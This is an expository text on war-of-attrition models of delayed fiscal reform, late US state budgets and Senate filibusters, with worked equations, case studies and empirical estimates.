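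Greater uncertainty about the groups' costs makes it more likely that one of them suffers badly and leaves early, but it also gives each group more reason to wait, because its rival may be the one suffering badly. Alesina and Drazen analyze the case in which poorer groups suffer more from inflation and nobody can observe incomes. If incomes become more dispersed while the expected income of the poorer group stays the same, the incentive to wait has the stronger effect and reform comes later. The poorer group still loses, because it has the higher cost.

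Alesina and Drazen argue that if everyone could see which group had the higher cost, that group would concede immediately. But in the basic game, known costs also allow equilibria in which both sides hold out, so their argument depends on treating immediate concession as the plausible equilibrium. Martinelli and Escorza (2004), in *When Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, studied cases in which costs are partly visible. They found that when the groups differ visibly at the outset, a conflict is less likely and the expected delay is shorter, and that accurate shared information about costs may remove the delay. Between visibly unequal groups, a wider gap between the two reform plans makes a conflict less likely but lengthens the expected delay.

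### France between the wars

Alesina and Drazen call France in the early 1920s a textbook example. By then it was clear that German reparations would not solve the country's budget problem. In the autumn of 1922 the finance minister, a centrist, proposed raising income tax by 20% across the board. The Conservatives wanted higher indirect taxes, which fell mostly on the poor, and a less progressive income tax. The Socialists wanted lower indirect taxes, a more progressive income tax and a capital levy (a tax on wealth).

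Both opposed the minister's plan, and the Chamber of Deputies did not approve it. Over the next eighteen months of inaction, inflation rose sharply, capital left the country and speculators attacked the franc. The Chamber passed a conservative tax bill in March 1924, but that spring voters elected a left-wing coalition, which could not agree on the capital levy. The deadlock ended in 1926 under Raymond Poincaré, who raised indirect taxes and the income tax on the lower middle class while substantially cutting rates for the richest. His programme closely resembled one he had attempted in 1924. Britain also had a large deficit after the war, but the Conservatives dominated its politics and closed it quickly, on terms that suited their own voters.

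The French left eventually put up with terms it had fought for years, as the game predicts. It is less clear that the left conceded in the model's sense, by deciding that another month of inflation was not worth the chance of winning. Power had moved to the right, and Alesina and Drazen count this as a concession because the losing side stopped blocking the programme. They accept that voters may also turn to a party because they think it will handle a crisis better, regardless of how much either side loses by waiting. The model also cannot explain why both sides refused the intermediate plan proposed in 1922, because it fixes the two shares and so rules out such plans.

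Large deficits returned in the 1930s with the Depression. A series of short-lived governments failed to agree on a budget between 1932 and 1936, and the parties argued at length over a plan to cut public salaries by 20%. This time prices were falling, and the deadlock was still unresolved when the Second World War broke out. Alesina and Drazen suggest that without high inflation the crisis may never have hurt any group enough to make it concede. Inflation at least measures the cost of waiting independently of the outcome, but the comparison covers only two episodes, and much else had changed between them.

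### Crises and foreign aid

If higher waiting costs bring reform forward, a crisis could leave a country better off. *The Benefits of Crises for Economic Reforms* (Drazen and Grilli, 1990) presents a model in which very high inflation gives the groups a reason to end their conflict, and the benefit of earlier reform can outweigh the damage from the inflation.

A crisis that triples the monthly cost of the dispute benefits the groups only if they settle in less than a third of the original time. In the basic game, they take exactly a third of that time on average, so they gain nothing. Drazen and Grilli report a similar result for indexation, which delays reform and raises inflation but leaves expected welfare unchanged. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, argue that a crisis is most likely to speed up reform if it makes one group particularly weak, because that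 group soon realises it will lose.

Foreign aid is often thought to have the opposite effect of a crisis, delaying reform by making life without it more bearable. Alesina and colleagues point out that this holds for aid that makes every group better off, while aid that strengthens only one group may end the contest sooner.

The timing of the aid also matters. In Alesina and Drazen's model, if a donor pays off part of the government's debt without warning, the stake and the waiting cost fall in the same proportion, so the date of reform does not change. But donors usually debate aid in public long before they pay it. For example, George Marshall proposed American aid to Europe in June 1947, and Congress did not pass the plan until the following spring.

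When a donor announces aid in advance, both groups have more reason to concede, because the loser will pay its share of a smaller bill. But the bill shrinks only when the money arrives, which is a reason to hold out until then. Groups that inflation hurts badly concede sooner than they would have, while groups that it hurts less wait for the money. If the donor announces the aid early in the deadlock, a group that inflation hurts badly may still be holding out, and reform is likely to come sooner. After several years, only groups that it hurts less remain, and the same announcement delays reform. A long gap between the promise and the payment makes delay more likely.

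These results assume a fixed split of the burden. Hsieh (2000), in *Bargaining over reform*, let the two groups negotiate their shares instead. A crisis still makes delay less likely, but aid that reduces the cost of reform makes the delay longer. The argument that crises reduce delay therefore depends less on the fixed split than the argument for early aid does.

In *Delay in Fiscal Reform*, Katayama (2008) also allowed bargaining, with the groups taking turns to make offers while each remained uncertain about the other. The groups agree sooner on average than in Alesina and Drazen's game if they are patient enough or if the fixed shares would have been very unequal. Some delay remains because groups still hold out to show that they are tough. Even when a budget can be divided, each side wants to convince the other that it deserves the better share, which partly answers the objection that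 politicians could split the difference.

### Evidence from many countries

Alesina and colleagues tested the model's predictions on rich and developing countries between 1960 and 2003. They counted a country as in crisis if its deficit or inflation rate was in the worst quarter of all country-years in their data, which meant a deficit of at least 4.75% of GDP or inflation of at least 14.05%. They measured how much the deficit or inflation changed over the following one to four years, without trying to identify individual reforms. Their estimates allowed for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all countries in the same year.

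The table gives their estimates for the first year, in percentage points. The first figure in each pair is how much more the deficit or inflation fell after a crisis year than after other years, in countries without the named feature. The second is the additional fall in countries with that feature. An asterisk marks additional falls that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Feature | Deficit: fall without it, extra fall with it | Inflation: fall without it, extra fall with it |
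|---|---|---|
| Directly elected president | 1.5, 1.9 | 3.7, 7.9 |
| Executive's party has a majority in the legislature | 1.6, 1.1 | 5.2, 5.0 |
| Proportional representation | 2.3, −0.7* | 4.4, 6.6* |
| IMF programme | 2.3, 0.6* | 6.7, 5.2* |

Deficits and inflation both fell after crises, much more so under strong executives. Alesina and colleagues expected this because the opposition loses more by continuing to block a reform when the executive is strong. They also measured the legal and political limits on the executive on a seven-point scale. Their estimates imply that in the first year after a crisis, the deficit falls by about 3.7% of GDP where the executive is least constrained and by 1.4% where it is most constrained. The difference for inflation was not statistically significant.

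New governments also cut deficits more. Each additional year left in the term was associated with a deficit reduction larger by 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP. The model can explain this, since an election may reveal which side is stronger, but so can politicians' reluctance to raise taxes just before a vote. Alesina and colleagues admit that the two explanations are hard to tell apart. They did not find this pattern for inflation.

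Programmes run by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments on condition that they change their policies, made no significant difference to deficits after a crisis until the fourth year. With a programme, inflation fell by an additional 13 percentage points after two years and 21 after three. But countries that agree to a programme may already be more willing to reform, and Alesina and colleagues did not have the data to separate this from the programme's effect.

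The finding that crises lead to improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because an unusually high deficit will often fall the next year without any reform, when a recession ends or a one-off expense disappears. The differences between political systems are more informative. In crisis years, countries with presidential systems had smaller deficits on average than parliamentary ones (6.6% of GDP against 7.7%) but reduced them by more. A worse starting point therefore cannot explain the larger fall, though more volatile budgets in presidential systems might.

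Countries with proportional representation reduced inflation more after crises than other countries did, which runs against the theory because proportional representation tends to produce weaker governments. The difference was statistically significant from the second year. When Alesina and colleagues added controls for income, trade and financial development, it was no longer significant in the first two years.

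The earlier studies they review also have mixed results. Drazen and Easterly looked at countries in the worst tenth for various economic problems and found evidence that high inflation leads to reform, but not that large budget deficits do. Alesina and colleagues, however, later found especially large cuts where deficits had exceeded 10.6% of GDP. The slow pace of reform after the financial crisis that began in 2007 is a more recent difficulty for the idea that crises lead to reform. Credit Writedowns' *Do economic crises lead to policy reform?* cites Greece to show that even an extremely severe economic crisis may not be enough, and proposes that political crises do more to cause reform.

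In what Alesina and colleagues describe as the only earlier explicit test of the model, Hamann and Prati studied attempts to end inflation of more than 40% a year. They found that reform was more likely to succeed where inflation had been higher, and more likely to happen just after a change of leader. It did not become more likely as time passed. This last result is not evidence against the model, which predicts that the concession rate falls over time. Only the chance that a reform has happened by a given date should grow. Alesina and colleagues nevertheless treat the result as a failed prediction and suggest that indexation had made waiting easier.

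A more serious limitation is that the tests do not measure concessions. Alesina and colleagues measured whether deficits fell but left the question of which groups paid for future work. The estimates are consistent with a war of attrition, but they would look much the same if strong executives reformed faster only because fewer pivotal voters had to agree.

### When voters do not know who will gain

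In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) explain how a beneficial reform can stall even when nobody is holding out for a better deal. A reform might make 60 of 100 voters better off by 20 each and the other 40 worse off by 20 each. Forty of the winners work in an industry that is certain to benefit. The other 60 voters know that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, but not who. Each expects to lose 6.7 on average, so they all vote against the reform and it fails by 60 votes to 40, even though it would have raised total income by 400 and a majority would have liked the result.

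Uncertainty about who will win and lose can also help a bad or unpopular reform to pass, but voters then find out who has lost and can repeal it. If they reject a reform, they learn nothing and have no reason to vote differently next time, so Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that this uncertainty favours the status quo. The winners could promise to compensate the losers, but once the reform was in place they would have a majority and could break the promise.

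Fernandez and Rodrik's main examples are the trade reforms in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments imposed these reforms against the wishes of business, which then became the reforms' staunchest defender. Ciccone (2001), in a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, accepts that voters may reject a reform because they are uncertain who will gain from it, but disputes that this creates a general bias toward the status quo. Once a reform is in force, some workers who would have opposed it move to the industries that benefit and then vote to keep it. In Fernandez and Rodrik's trade model, uncertainty can therefore help a reform to pass and to last.

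Alesina and Drazen describe the two accounts as "not inconsistent", and different reforms may stall for different reasons. But the accounts make different predictions. In a war of attrition, the groups know roughly who would pay under each plan but are uncertain how long the others can hold out. The French parties of the 1920s fit this account, since they disputed which taxes would fall on whom. Factory owners facing a trade reform fit Fernandez and Rodrik's account better, because they could not tell whether their own firms would survive it.

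The two explanations also differ on what happens to a rejected plan. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, voters keep rejecting it until they learn something new about its effects or someone overrules them. In a war of attrition, the same plan can pass a few years later simply because one side is worn out. In July 1985, Israel's government adopted a programme that included many measures it had previously rejected, and Poincaré's two programmes show the same pattern. Attitudes after a reform also help distinguish the two explanations. If former opponents come to prefer the reform to any alternative, as business did in Turkey, they had probably misjudged how it would affect them. The loser of a war of attrition may be glad that the inflation is over but would still have preferred the rival plan.

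The cross-country estimates cannot show whether reforms stall because of a war of attrition or because voters are unsure whether they would gain, as Fernandez and Rodrik argue. A crisis makes the status quo worse, so it would also persuade some unsure voters to take a chance on reform, and a strong executive could overrule the rest. Publishing reliable figures on who would gain and lose if a stalled reform passed would be a better test. The figures could change votes if uncertainty is the cause, but they should make little difference if groups already know who will pay and are waiting for the other side to give in.

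## Late budgets in US state governments

Researchers can measure delays in US state budgets to the day. A state needs a new budget every year or two, whether or not anyone wants new laws, and the old one expires on a fixed date, usually 30 June. The delay is the number of days from then until the new budget becomes law. Researchers studying delayed budget reforms, by contrast, have to estimate when each dispute began and can seldom name the day it ended. Counting laws is a poorer measure of deadlock, because a legislature that passes few of them may have little it wants to change.

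In *Late Budgets*, Andersen, Lassen and Nielsen (2010) used these delays to test the war-of-attrition model. They adapted Alesina and Drazen's version, which concerned rare crises, to ordinary budgets. They also replaced the economic damage from waiting with harm to the politicians themselves, who face voters' disapproval and must keep negotiating, lobbying and answering the press.

### A model of the annual budget

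Two players, such as a governor and a legislature or the leaders of two chambers, have to divide the state's revenue between two kinds of spending. Each prefers a different kind, and each can veto any budget. When one concedes, the other sets the whole budget. This rules out compromise, a restriction that Andersen and colleagues call a major simplification.

Both players judge a budget against a baseline. In the 1990s, 34 states used the previous year's spending as their baseline and 16 used the cost of providing the same services again. The players are loss averse, meaning that a cut below the baseline hurts them more than an equal increase pleases them.

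Suppose the governor prefers schools and the legislature prefers roads. Each values a dollar for its favourite at 1.5 times a dollar for the other, and a dollar cut counts twice as much as a dollar added. If revenue is 100 million above the baseline, the winner spends the extra money on its favourite. That is worth 150 to the winner and 100 to the loser, so the stake, meaning the difference between winning and losing, is 50. If revenue is 100 million below the baseline, the winner takes the whole cut from the other side's favourite. The winner loses 200 and the loser 300, so the stake is 100.

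If revenue has not changed, neither side gains by changing last year's budget, so both accept it at once. The governor could move a dollar from roads to schools, but the cut would count as a loss of 2 and the increase as a gain of 1.5. This depends on the assumption that loss aversion is stronger than either side's preference for its favourite kind of spending, and Andersen and colleagues admit that the resulting behaviour is extreme.

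The model thus predicts longer delays when revenue rises or falls, and a longer delay after a fall than after an equal rise. It also predicts longer delays when the two sides' preferences are further apart. This is likely under divided government, when different parties control the governorship and the legislature, or the two chambers.

Waiting costs are private information. Each side's cost, c, lies somewhere between a low value, a, and a high value, b, with every value in between equally likely. The condition for conceding on a date, T, is the same as in Alesina and Drazen's model:

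v · λ(T) = c,

where v is the stake and λ(T) is the rival's concession rate on that date.

High-cost sides leave first. If everyone with a cost above c has already left, the remaining rivals have costs spread evenly between a and c, and the concession rate depends on how quickly that upper limit is falling. The condition requires the rate to equal c/v, so the limit must fall at a speed of c(c − a)/v. A side with the highest possible cost, b, leaves on the first day. Working forward from there gives the concession date for every other cost:

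T(c) = (v/a) · ln[c(b − a) / (b(c − a))].

The contest ends when the side with the higher cost leaves. Averaging over all possible pairs of costs gives its expected length:

v · [b − a − a · ln(b/a)] / (b − a)².

If the stake is 10 and each side's weekly cost of holding out is between 1 and 3, a side with a cost of 2 concedes after 2.9 weeks, one with a cost of 1.5 after 6.9 weeks, and one with a cost of 1.1 after about 20 weeks. The expected length of the deadlock is 2.25 weeks. Doubling the stake doubles this to 4.5 weeks, while raising the costs to between 2 and 4 shortens it to about 1.5 weeks.

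Each side's concession rate starts at 30% a week, because the first to concede have costs of about 3. The rate falls to 20% after 2.9 weeks and 15% after 6.9 weeks, and approaches 10% in a very long dispute. Half of these disputes would end within about nine days, but one in sixteen would last longer than 6.9 weeks.

### Twenty years of budget dates

Andersen and colleagues collected budget signing dates from 1988 to 2007 for every state except Alaska and Hawaii, using legislative websites, newspaper archives and a survey of state budget offices. Of the 736 budgets they could classify, 167 (23%) became law after the new fiscal year had begun. These were 31 days late on average, and the longest delay was 176 days. New York was late in all 20 years and North Carolina in 17, while more than half the states were never late.

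They measured changes in a state's finances by the change in its unemployment rate, which officials know sooner than most other economic figures. The table gives their estimates with and without a full set of controls. The estimates in days compare each state with itself in other years, and those for the chance of a late budget also compare states with one another. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

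| Change | Days later that the budget becomes law | Rise in the chance of a late budget, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rises by one percentage point | 6.9; 8.8 with controls | 7.8; 19.6 with controls |
| Unemployment falls by one percentage point | −2.9\*; −0.3\* with controls | 6.2; 13.2 with controls |
| Government is divided | 12.9; 13.5 with controls | 14.8; 24.5 with controls |
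| The state elects a governor that year | −8.5 with controls | No effect found |

A one-percentage-point rise in unemployment therefore delays the budget by about a week, and divided government delays it by about two weeks. The journal version, *Late Budgets* (Andersen, Lassen and Nielsen, 2012), reports the same share of late budgets and again identifies changing economic circumstances and divided government as the main causes.

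The estimates for falling unemployment test the model's least obvious prediction, that extra money can make agreement harder. Falling unemployment made a late budget more likely, but it did not lengthen the talks on average. In states without a stabilisation fund, which saves revenue in good years for use in bad ones, a fall of one percentage point delayed the budget by more than two weeks, but this effect disappeared in states with a fund. This fits the model, since a fund that takes the surplus leaves less money to dispute. But the funds did not shorten delays when unemployment rose, perhaps because some were nearly empty when states needed them.

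In the model, the stake is the change in revenue multiplied by a measure of how far the two sides disagree. Divided government should therefore matter little when revenue is stable, and a recession should matter little when the two sides want the same things. The 2010 regressions do not test this more specific prediction, because they add the two effects instead of multiplying them. A better test of the model would estimate how much more a recession delays budgets under divided government than under unified government.

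Divided government could also coincide with late budgets for other reasons, for instance if closely contested states have more quarrelsome politics. To account for this, Kirkland and Phillips (2018), in *Is Divided Government a Cause of Legislative Delay?*, compared states where a few votes in close elections produced divided government with states where a few votes prevented it. These states should otherwise be similar, so a difference in delay is probably an effect of divided government. Kirkland and Phillips found compelling evidence that divided government causes delay.

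### What a late budget costs the people who negotiate it

The consequences of missing the deadline differ widely between states. Maine sent 10,000 state workers home without pay in 1991, when its budget was 18 days late. Other states pass temporary budgets or have laws that automatically continue some spending. Louk and Gamage (2015) argue that "no meaningful default outcome exists" under current American budget rules, because failing to agree can shut down services that almost everyone wants to keep.

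Klarner, Phillips and Muckler (2012) explain late budgets mainly by these differences. They argue that a late budget has political and private costs for lawmakers, that these costs depend on a state's institutions and political circumstances, and that higher costs give lawmakers more reason to settle. Their data on when every state adopted its budget over 46 years confirmed this. Differences in cost also helped explain why delays differ between levels of government and, less clearly, within the federal government.

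Andersen and colleagues found a similar pattern. States where a late budget would force a shutdown finished their budgets two to three weeks earlier than other states. Budgets also became law about six weeks earlier where the legislature had to end its regular session before the fiscal year ended. Part of that difference is automatic, because these legislatures have to vote earlier whether or not there is a dispute, but they were also less likely to miss the start of the fiscal year.

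Part-time legislators should also be in more of a hurry, since most have other jobs to return to. The evidence for this is weaker, because full-time legislatures were associated with later budgets only in estimates that left out state population, and large states tend to have full-time legislatures. Requiring a two-thirds vote to pass a budget, which many people blamed for California's late budgets, had no detectable effect on delays.

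The findings about shutdowns could reflect reverse causation. In *Lessons from state governments about the government shutdown*, Lassen reports that states with rules softening the effects of a late budget have more late budgets and longer delays. The rules could cause this by making it easier to wait, but Lassen thinks it more likely that states that are often late eventually pass laws to make lateness less painful. A state that has never missed a deadline can also threaten a shutdown without having to carry it out. One budget director told Lassen's team that his state had never had a late budget and never would.

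Kirkland and Phillips found some evidence that divided government is more likely to cause delay where lawmakers lose little from it. In an interview in Grossmann's *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns*, Kirkland said that some states are late year after year, while others face more disastrous consequences and get their work done.

In 2009, California ran out of money and began paying contractors, local governments and taxpayers with IOUs, which raised the cost of delaying the budget for a few weeks. The budget passed 24 days late, sooner than a simple forecast from the state's earlier delays had predicted. A war of attrition should end sooner when the cost of waiting jumps. However, California's next budget was more than three months late.

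Voters also punish legislators for late budgets, mainly those in the majority party. Andersen, Lassen and Nielsen (2018), in *Irresponsible Parties, Responsible Voters*, followed incumbents in the lower houses of 31 states through 242 elections. When a legislature had missed its own deadline for every budget since the last election, its majority-party members were 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points less likely to keep their seats than if it had missed none. Minority-party members' chance of re-election did not change significantly, though several estimates suggest that they became slightly less likely to lose their seats to the majority party.

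This is a problem for the 2010 model, which draws both sides' losses from the same range. If a Republican legislature faces a Democratic governor, both sides can see that Republican legislators will lose more seats if the budget is late, so the legislature should concede early. The governor's party may even gain seats from the delay. If so, it is no longer clear that holding out hurts both sides, which is one of the two conditions for a war of attrition.

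Polarisation should lengthen disputes by raising the stakes. Birkhead notes in *State Budgetary Delays in an Era of Party Polarization* that the parties in nearly half of state governments are further apart than those in Congress, and that the gap is slowly growing. In 2010, Andersen and colleagues found no sign that divided government caused longer delays where the parties were more polarised, but Lassen later mentioned results from another draft paper suggesting that polarisation does make budgets late.

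### Pennsylvania and North Carolina

The cost of waiting for a budget fell suddenly in Pennsylvania in 2009, when the state's Supreme Court ruled that state workers must be paid even without one. In Pennsylvania Capital-Star's *Why elections mean faster state budgets in Pennsylvania* (2026), Republican strategist Christopher Nicholas recalled that the threat of missed paydays had been a "big cudgel" for reaching a deal. Local banks had set up loan programmes for state workers during earlier disputes. Since the ruling, Pennsylvania has had one dispute of 270 days, longer than any delay in the 48 states between 1988 and 2007, and another of 135 days in 2025.

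Because judges changed the rule, this case is less open to Lassen's objection that states with late budgets vote to reduce the consequences of lateness. But the ruling cannot be the whole explanation, because late budgets had already become more common after 2003, when a long period of mostly divided government began.

In 2025, the harm fell largely on people outside the negotiations. In a survey of nearly 200 community service organisations, most had used up their emergency funds, and close to half had cut staff, working hours or services. Nicholas pointed out that such effects take months to appear. One side may even have wanted a delay. Anthony Williams, a Democratic state senator, believes that Republicans have a reason to make every budget at least slightly late, because they can use late budgets against Governor Josh Shapiro if he runs for president. If Williams is right, Republicans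 benefit from the first days of delay.

The 2026 budget was less than two weeks late. The governorship, the whole House and half the Senate were up for election that autumn, and over the previous two decades, talks had lasted about three times as long in years without elections. An obvious explanation is that legislators wanted to go home and campaign, which raised their waiting costs. Nikil Saval, another Democratic senator, said that legislators also avoid controversial subjects in election years and lower their expectations early, sometimes as soon as the governor's budget speech in February.

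In 2026, lawmakers put off regulating and taxing skill games (machines similar to slot machines), even though a court had ordered them to act by October. They also balanced the budget on paper by postponing Medicaid payments. In the model, a higher cost of waiting and a smaller stake both shorten the contest, so the election-year estimates cannot distinguish between them. The behaviour is very different, however, because a higher cost of waiting makes one side give in on the disputed issue, while the stake shrinks when both sides leave that issue for next year.

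North Carolina went much longer without a budget. Michels (2026), in *NC budget agreement finally reached*, reported a deal on 1 July 2026, about a year late. State agencies had been operating at 2023 spending levels. A Democratic legislator quoted in ABC11's *North Carolina budget nears completion with focus on pay raises* (2026) said it had been 1,000 days since the last budget passed. The governor was a Democrat, but the main dispute was between Republicans in the two chambers. According to Jones, in *With no budget, NCGOP is showing kingly entitlement*, an opinion column critical of the party, the House wanted substantial raises for teachers and a pause in the state's income tax cuts, while the Senate wanted to continue its usual tax cuts.

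The two chambers match the model's players well because each had a veto and their priorities differed. They lost little by waiting, since the status quo kept agencies open. Some of the tax cuts that the House wanted to pause were already under way, so the Senate may have lost less than the House. The ending fits the model less well. Wagner (2026) reported in *With lawmakers' target date for a budget looming* that the leaders of the two chambers presented an outline agreement in May, and the final budget combined pay rises with tax cuts. The governor objected to several of its tax and policy measures but accepted it because it raised pay for teachers and police, according to Michels (2026) in *Gov. Stein signs NC budget as a compromise measure with legislators*.

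Vaughan reported in *Millions of dollars in new NC spending bill* that Republicans lost full control of the legislature that November. This is consistent with the 2018 study of voters, though a single election has many causes.

Even states that usually pass budgets on time can have long disputes. South Carolina had no late budgets between 1988 and 2007, but WFAE's *South Carolina budget stalemate stretches into third week* (2026) described a dispute that had lasted three weeks by 21 July, when more than six hours of talks failed.

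### Attrition or slow bargaining

Most of this evidence also fits a model in which the two sides bargain toward a compromise. Klarner and colleagues argue that lawmakers settle when delay would hurt them badly, even if they have to compromise on their policy aims. In the war of attrition, the same harm makes one side give in completely. Both explanations predict later budgets when the parties disagree more and when delay does lawmakers little harm, and the state data support these relationships best.

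Kousser and Phillips (2007), in *The Roots of Executive Power*, describe state budget talks as a "staring match", which sounds like a war of attrition. But they base their model on Rubinstein's (1982), in which two players take turns making offers on how to divide a dollar. The more patient player gets a larger share but not the whole dollar, and the players agree on the first offer if each knows how patient the other is. The model can therefore explain a late budget only with an added assumption, such as private information, but it allows for the mixed settlements that North Carolina reached.

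Federal spending bills also suggest that compromise matters. Woon and Anderson (2012), in *Political Bargaining and the Timing of Congressional Appropriations*, studied these bills for fiscal years 1977 to 2009. Delays were shorter when key players were ideologically closer, as both explanations predict. They were also shorter for bills with more benefits that legislators could divide among particular districts or groups. Such benefits make trades easier, whereas a winner-take-all game allows no trades.

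The timing of agreements could distinguish the theories more clearly. Andersen and colleagues found a large cluster of budgets signed on the last day of the old fiscal year. Their model does not predict this cluster, because its waiting costs build up steadily from the start of the talks. Even if costs jumped at the deadline, the model would predict faster concessions afterwards, not a rush on the final day. Bargaining models with deadlines explain the cluster better, although some governors choose that day to sign a budget agreed earlier.

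Of the late budgets, 13% became law on the first day of the new fiscal year. If the rate of agreement had been constant, with the same average delay of 31 days, only about 3% would have. This is consistent with the falling concession rate in Andersen and colleagues' model. But the late budgets include one-day overruns in Delaware and long fights in New York, and pooling them could produce the same pattern. Last-minute agreements that reached the governor after midnight would also add to the first-day total.

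The best test would compare each final budget with the two sides' opening proposals. Governors and chambers publish theirs months before the deadline, so a researcher could score how much of the disputed money each side obtained. If long delays usually ended with one side getting nearly all of it, that would be strong evidence for a war of attrition. The scoring would also have to cover concessions on other policies, such as climate. In Pennsylvania's 2025 budget, Saval named the state's withdrawal from the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a programme in which several states limit carbon emissions from power plants, as one of the things that "unlocked the rest of the budget". Republicans and some Democrats had wanted the withdrawal, and Saval had opposed it.

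## Filibusters in the US Senate

Most bills need only a simple majority to pass the 100-member US Senate, but senators must first end debate, and a minority can prevent that. Blocking a bill this way is called a filibuster, and the procedure for ending debate is called cloture. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, sixteen senators can propose cloture, the vote usually comes two session days later, and approval requires three-fifths of all senators, normally 60. Opponents can usually make the majority go through this process twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself.

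In a budget dispute both sides need a new budget, but in a filibuster one side is content with the status quo. The majority concedes by dropping the bill, and the minority concedes by letting it come to a vote.

### How obstruction became cheap

For most of the twentieth century, senators who wanted to block a bill had to keep talking. If they stopped, the bill could pass by majority vote (Feinleib, 2024, *Redesigning the Filibuster for More Effective Lawmaking in a Polarized Senate*). Strom Thurmond spoke for more than 24 hours against the civil rights bill of 1957, and the filibuster of the 1964 Civil Rights Act lasted 57 working days. These contests had the main features of a war of attrition, because the Senate could do nothing else in the meantime, so the majority lost time for its other bills while the minority wore itself out.

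Two changes in the 1970s greatly reduced the effort needed to obstruct a bill. The majority leader, Mike Mansfield, introduced a system under which the Senate debated a filibustered bill for a few hours a day and spent the rest of the day on other work. Then, in 1975, the Senate changed the requirement for cloture from two-thirds of the senators voting to three-fifths of all senators, according to the Senate's official history.

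The second change made cloture easier when all 100 senators voted, because the majority now needed 60 votes instead of 67. But it also meant that opponents no longer had to turn up. Under the old rule, if only 75 senators voted, 50 votes were enough to end debate, so at least 26 opponents had to be there to prevent it. Fong (2023), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Filibuster Reforms*, points out that under the new rule a vote of 59 to 1 leaves the debate open, so the other opponents don't need to be there.

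Mesa (2026) explains in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* that a senator today can simply object instead of holding the floor. The majority usually doesn't bring up a bill without 60 supporters, deterred by a threat that Fong calls a silent filibuster. Nominations and certain budget bills are exempt from the 60-vote requirement, but any bill on Puerto Rico's status would be subject to it.

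### A contest with a fixed end

*The Filibuster as a War of Attrition* (Dion, Boehmke and colleagues, 2016) models the filibuster as a contest in which neither side knows how willing the other is to fight. The model is a form of the game that David Kreps and Robert Wilson published in 1982 to study how firms build reputations. Each side can be strong or weak, as in the models that use stubborn types to select an equilibrium, but here the strong types gain from the fight itself. A majority is strong if its voters reward it more for fighting than for passing other bills. A minority is strong if its voters' approval outweighs the effort of holding the floor. Weak types lose by fighting and hope the other side will give in.

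The contest must end by a known date, such as the close of a two-year Congress, when all unpassed bills die. Let time, t, run from 0 to 1 over the available period, and measure gains and losses in units of what a weak side would lose by fighting for the whole period. Winning at the start is worth a to the majority (Side 1) and b to the minority (Side 2). The prize shrinks as time runs out because the winner has less of the period left to enjoy it, so by time t it is worth a(1 − t) to Side 1.

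A weak side loses 1 per unit of time, so the usual indifference condition for Side 1 sets Side 2's concession rate, λ:

λ · a(1 − t) = 1, so λ = 1/[a(1 − t)].

The rate rises over time because a weak side will keep fighting for a shrinking prize only if its chance of winning improves. When the prize stays the same and each side has private information about its costs, the game predicts a falling rate instead.

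Let q be the chance at the start that Side 2 is strong. While Side 2 holds out, this probability grows at the proportional rate λ, and by time t it has reached q(1 − t)^(−1/a). It equals 1, meaning that every weak Side 2 has left, when 1 − t = q^a. The date is therefore

t* = 1 − q^a.

If p is the chance that Side 1 is strong, the same reasoning shows that every weak Side 1 has left by date 1 − p^b. As in Abreu and Gul's model, the weak types on both sides must finish leaving at the same time. If the two calculated dates differ, the earlier one is t*, and the side with the later date sometimes concedes at the start.

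Suppose a = b = 2 and p = q = 0.5. Then t* = 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so if the period lasts 100 days, any contest with a weak side ends by day 75. Both sides are strong in 25% of contests, and these last all 100 days.

| Day | Contests still going | Chance that a side still fighting is strong | Each side's concession rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 75% | 58% | 0.67% |
| 50 | 50% | 71% | 1% |
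| Just before 75 | 25% | 100% | 2% |
| After 75 | 25% | 100% | 0 |

The rate in the last column is an average over strong and weak sides. Weak sides make up a shrinking share of those remaining, so the rate for weak sides alone rises much faster, from 1% a day at the start to 3.4% on day 50.

### Why weaker minorities could mean more filibusters

Dion and colleagues say their model explains why filibusters became more common after the Senate made cloture easier. Fong illustrates the logic with a proposal to make filibusters harder for the minority to sustain. Under current rules, the majority is usually weak because it has other bills to pass, and the minority is usually strong because obstruction takes it little effort. The majority therefore expects to lose and doesn't start a fight. Under the proposal, some minorities would become weak, so more majorities would start one. A weak minority,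 knowing that many of these majorities were bluffing, would have more reason to resist.

In the game above, suppose the stakes are still 2 but the majority is strong 20% of the time and the minority 80%. The majority gives up at the start in 75% of cases. If the minority's chance of being strong falls to 50%, the majority gives up at the start in only 60% of cases. When there is a fight, weak sides may hold out until day 75 instead of day 36. The share of bills that pass rises from 4.5% to 15%, but the average time spent fighting over each bill also rises, from about 18 days to 21. This average includes bills dropped at the start.

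Supporters of two proposed rule changes expect them to reduce filibusters. Senator Jeff Merkley would prevent filibustering senators from resting during quorum calls, which suspend business until 51 senators are present. The political scientist Norman Ornstein would require opponents of a bill to produce 41 votes to keep debate open, which would force them to stay near the Capitol. Fong predicts that both changes would help the majority pass bills but would turn many silent filibusters into long public ones. Feinleib, who compares each side's gains and losses without modelling bluffs, expects Ornstein's change to make little difference by itself.

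### What the lengths of filibusters reveal

In *A duration estimator for a continuous time war of attrition game*, Boehmke, Dion and Shipan (2021) developed a statistical method for finding strong and weak types in data on how long contests last. They illustrated it with Senate filibusters and international crises.

The method treats the filibusters as a mixture of two groups that nobody can tell apart directly. In the first group, at least one side is weak, and every contest ends by t*, at a rate that rises until then. In the second, both sides are strong and neither concedes. If π is the share of contests in the second group, the share of all contests still going at time t is

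S(t) = π · S₂(t) + (1 − π) · S₁(t),

where S₁ and S₂ are the shares still going within each group, and S₁ falls to zero at t*. A contest that lasts beyond t* must belong to the second group, while a shorter one could belong to either, since something other than a concession may have cut it short. The method then finds the values of t* and π that make the observed lengths most probable.

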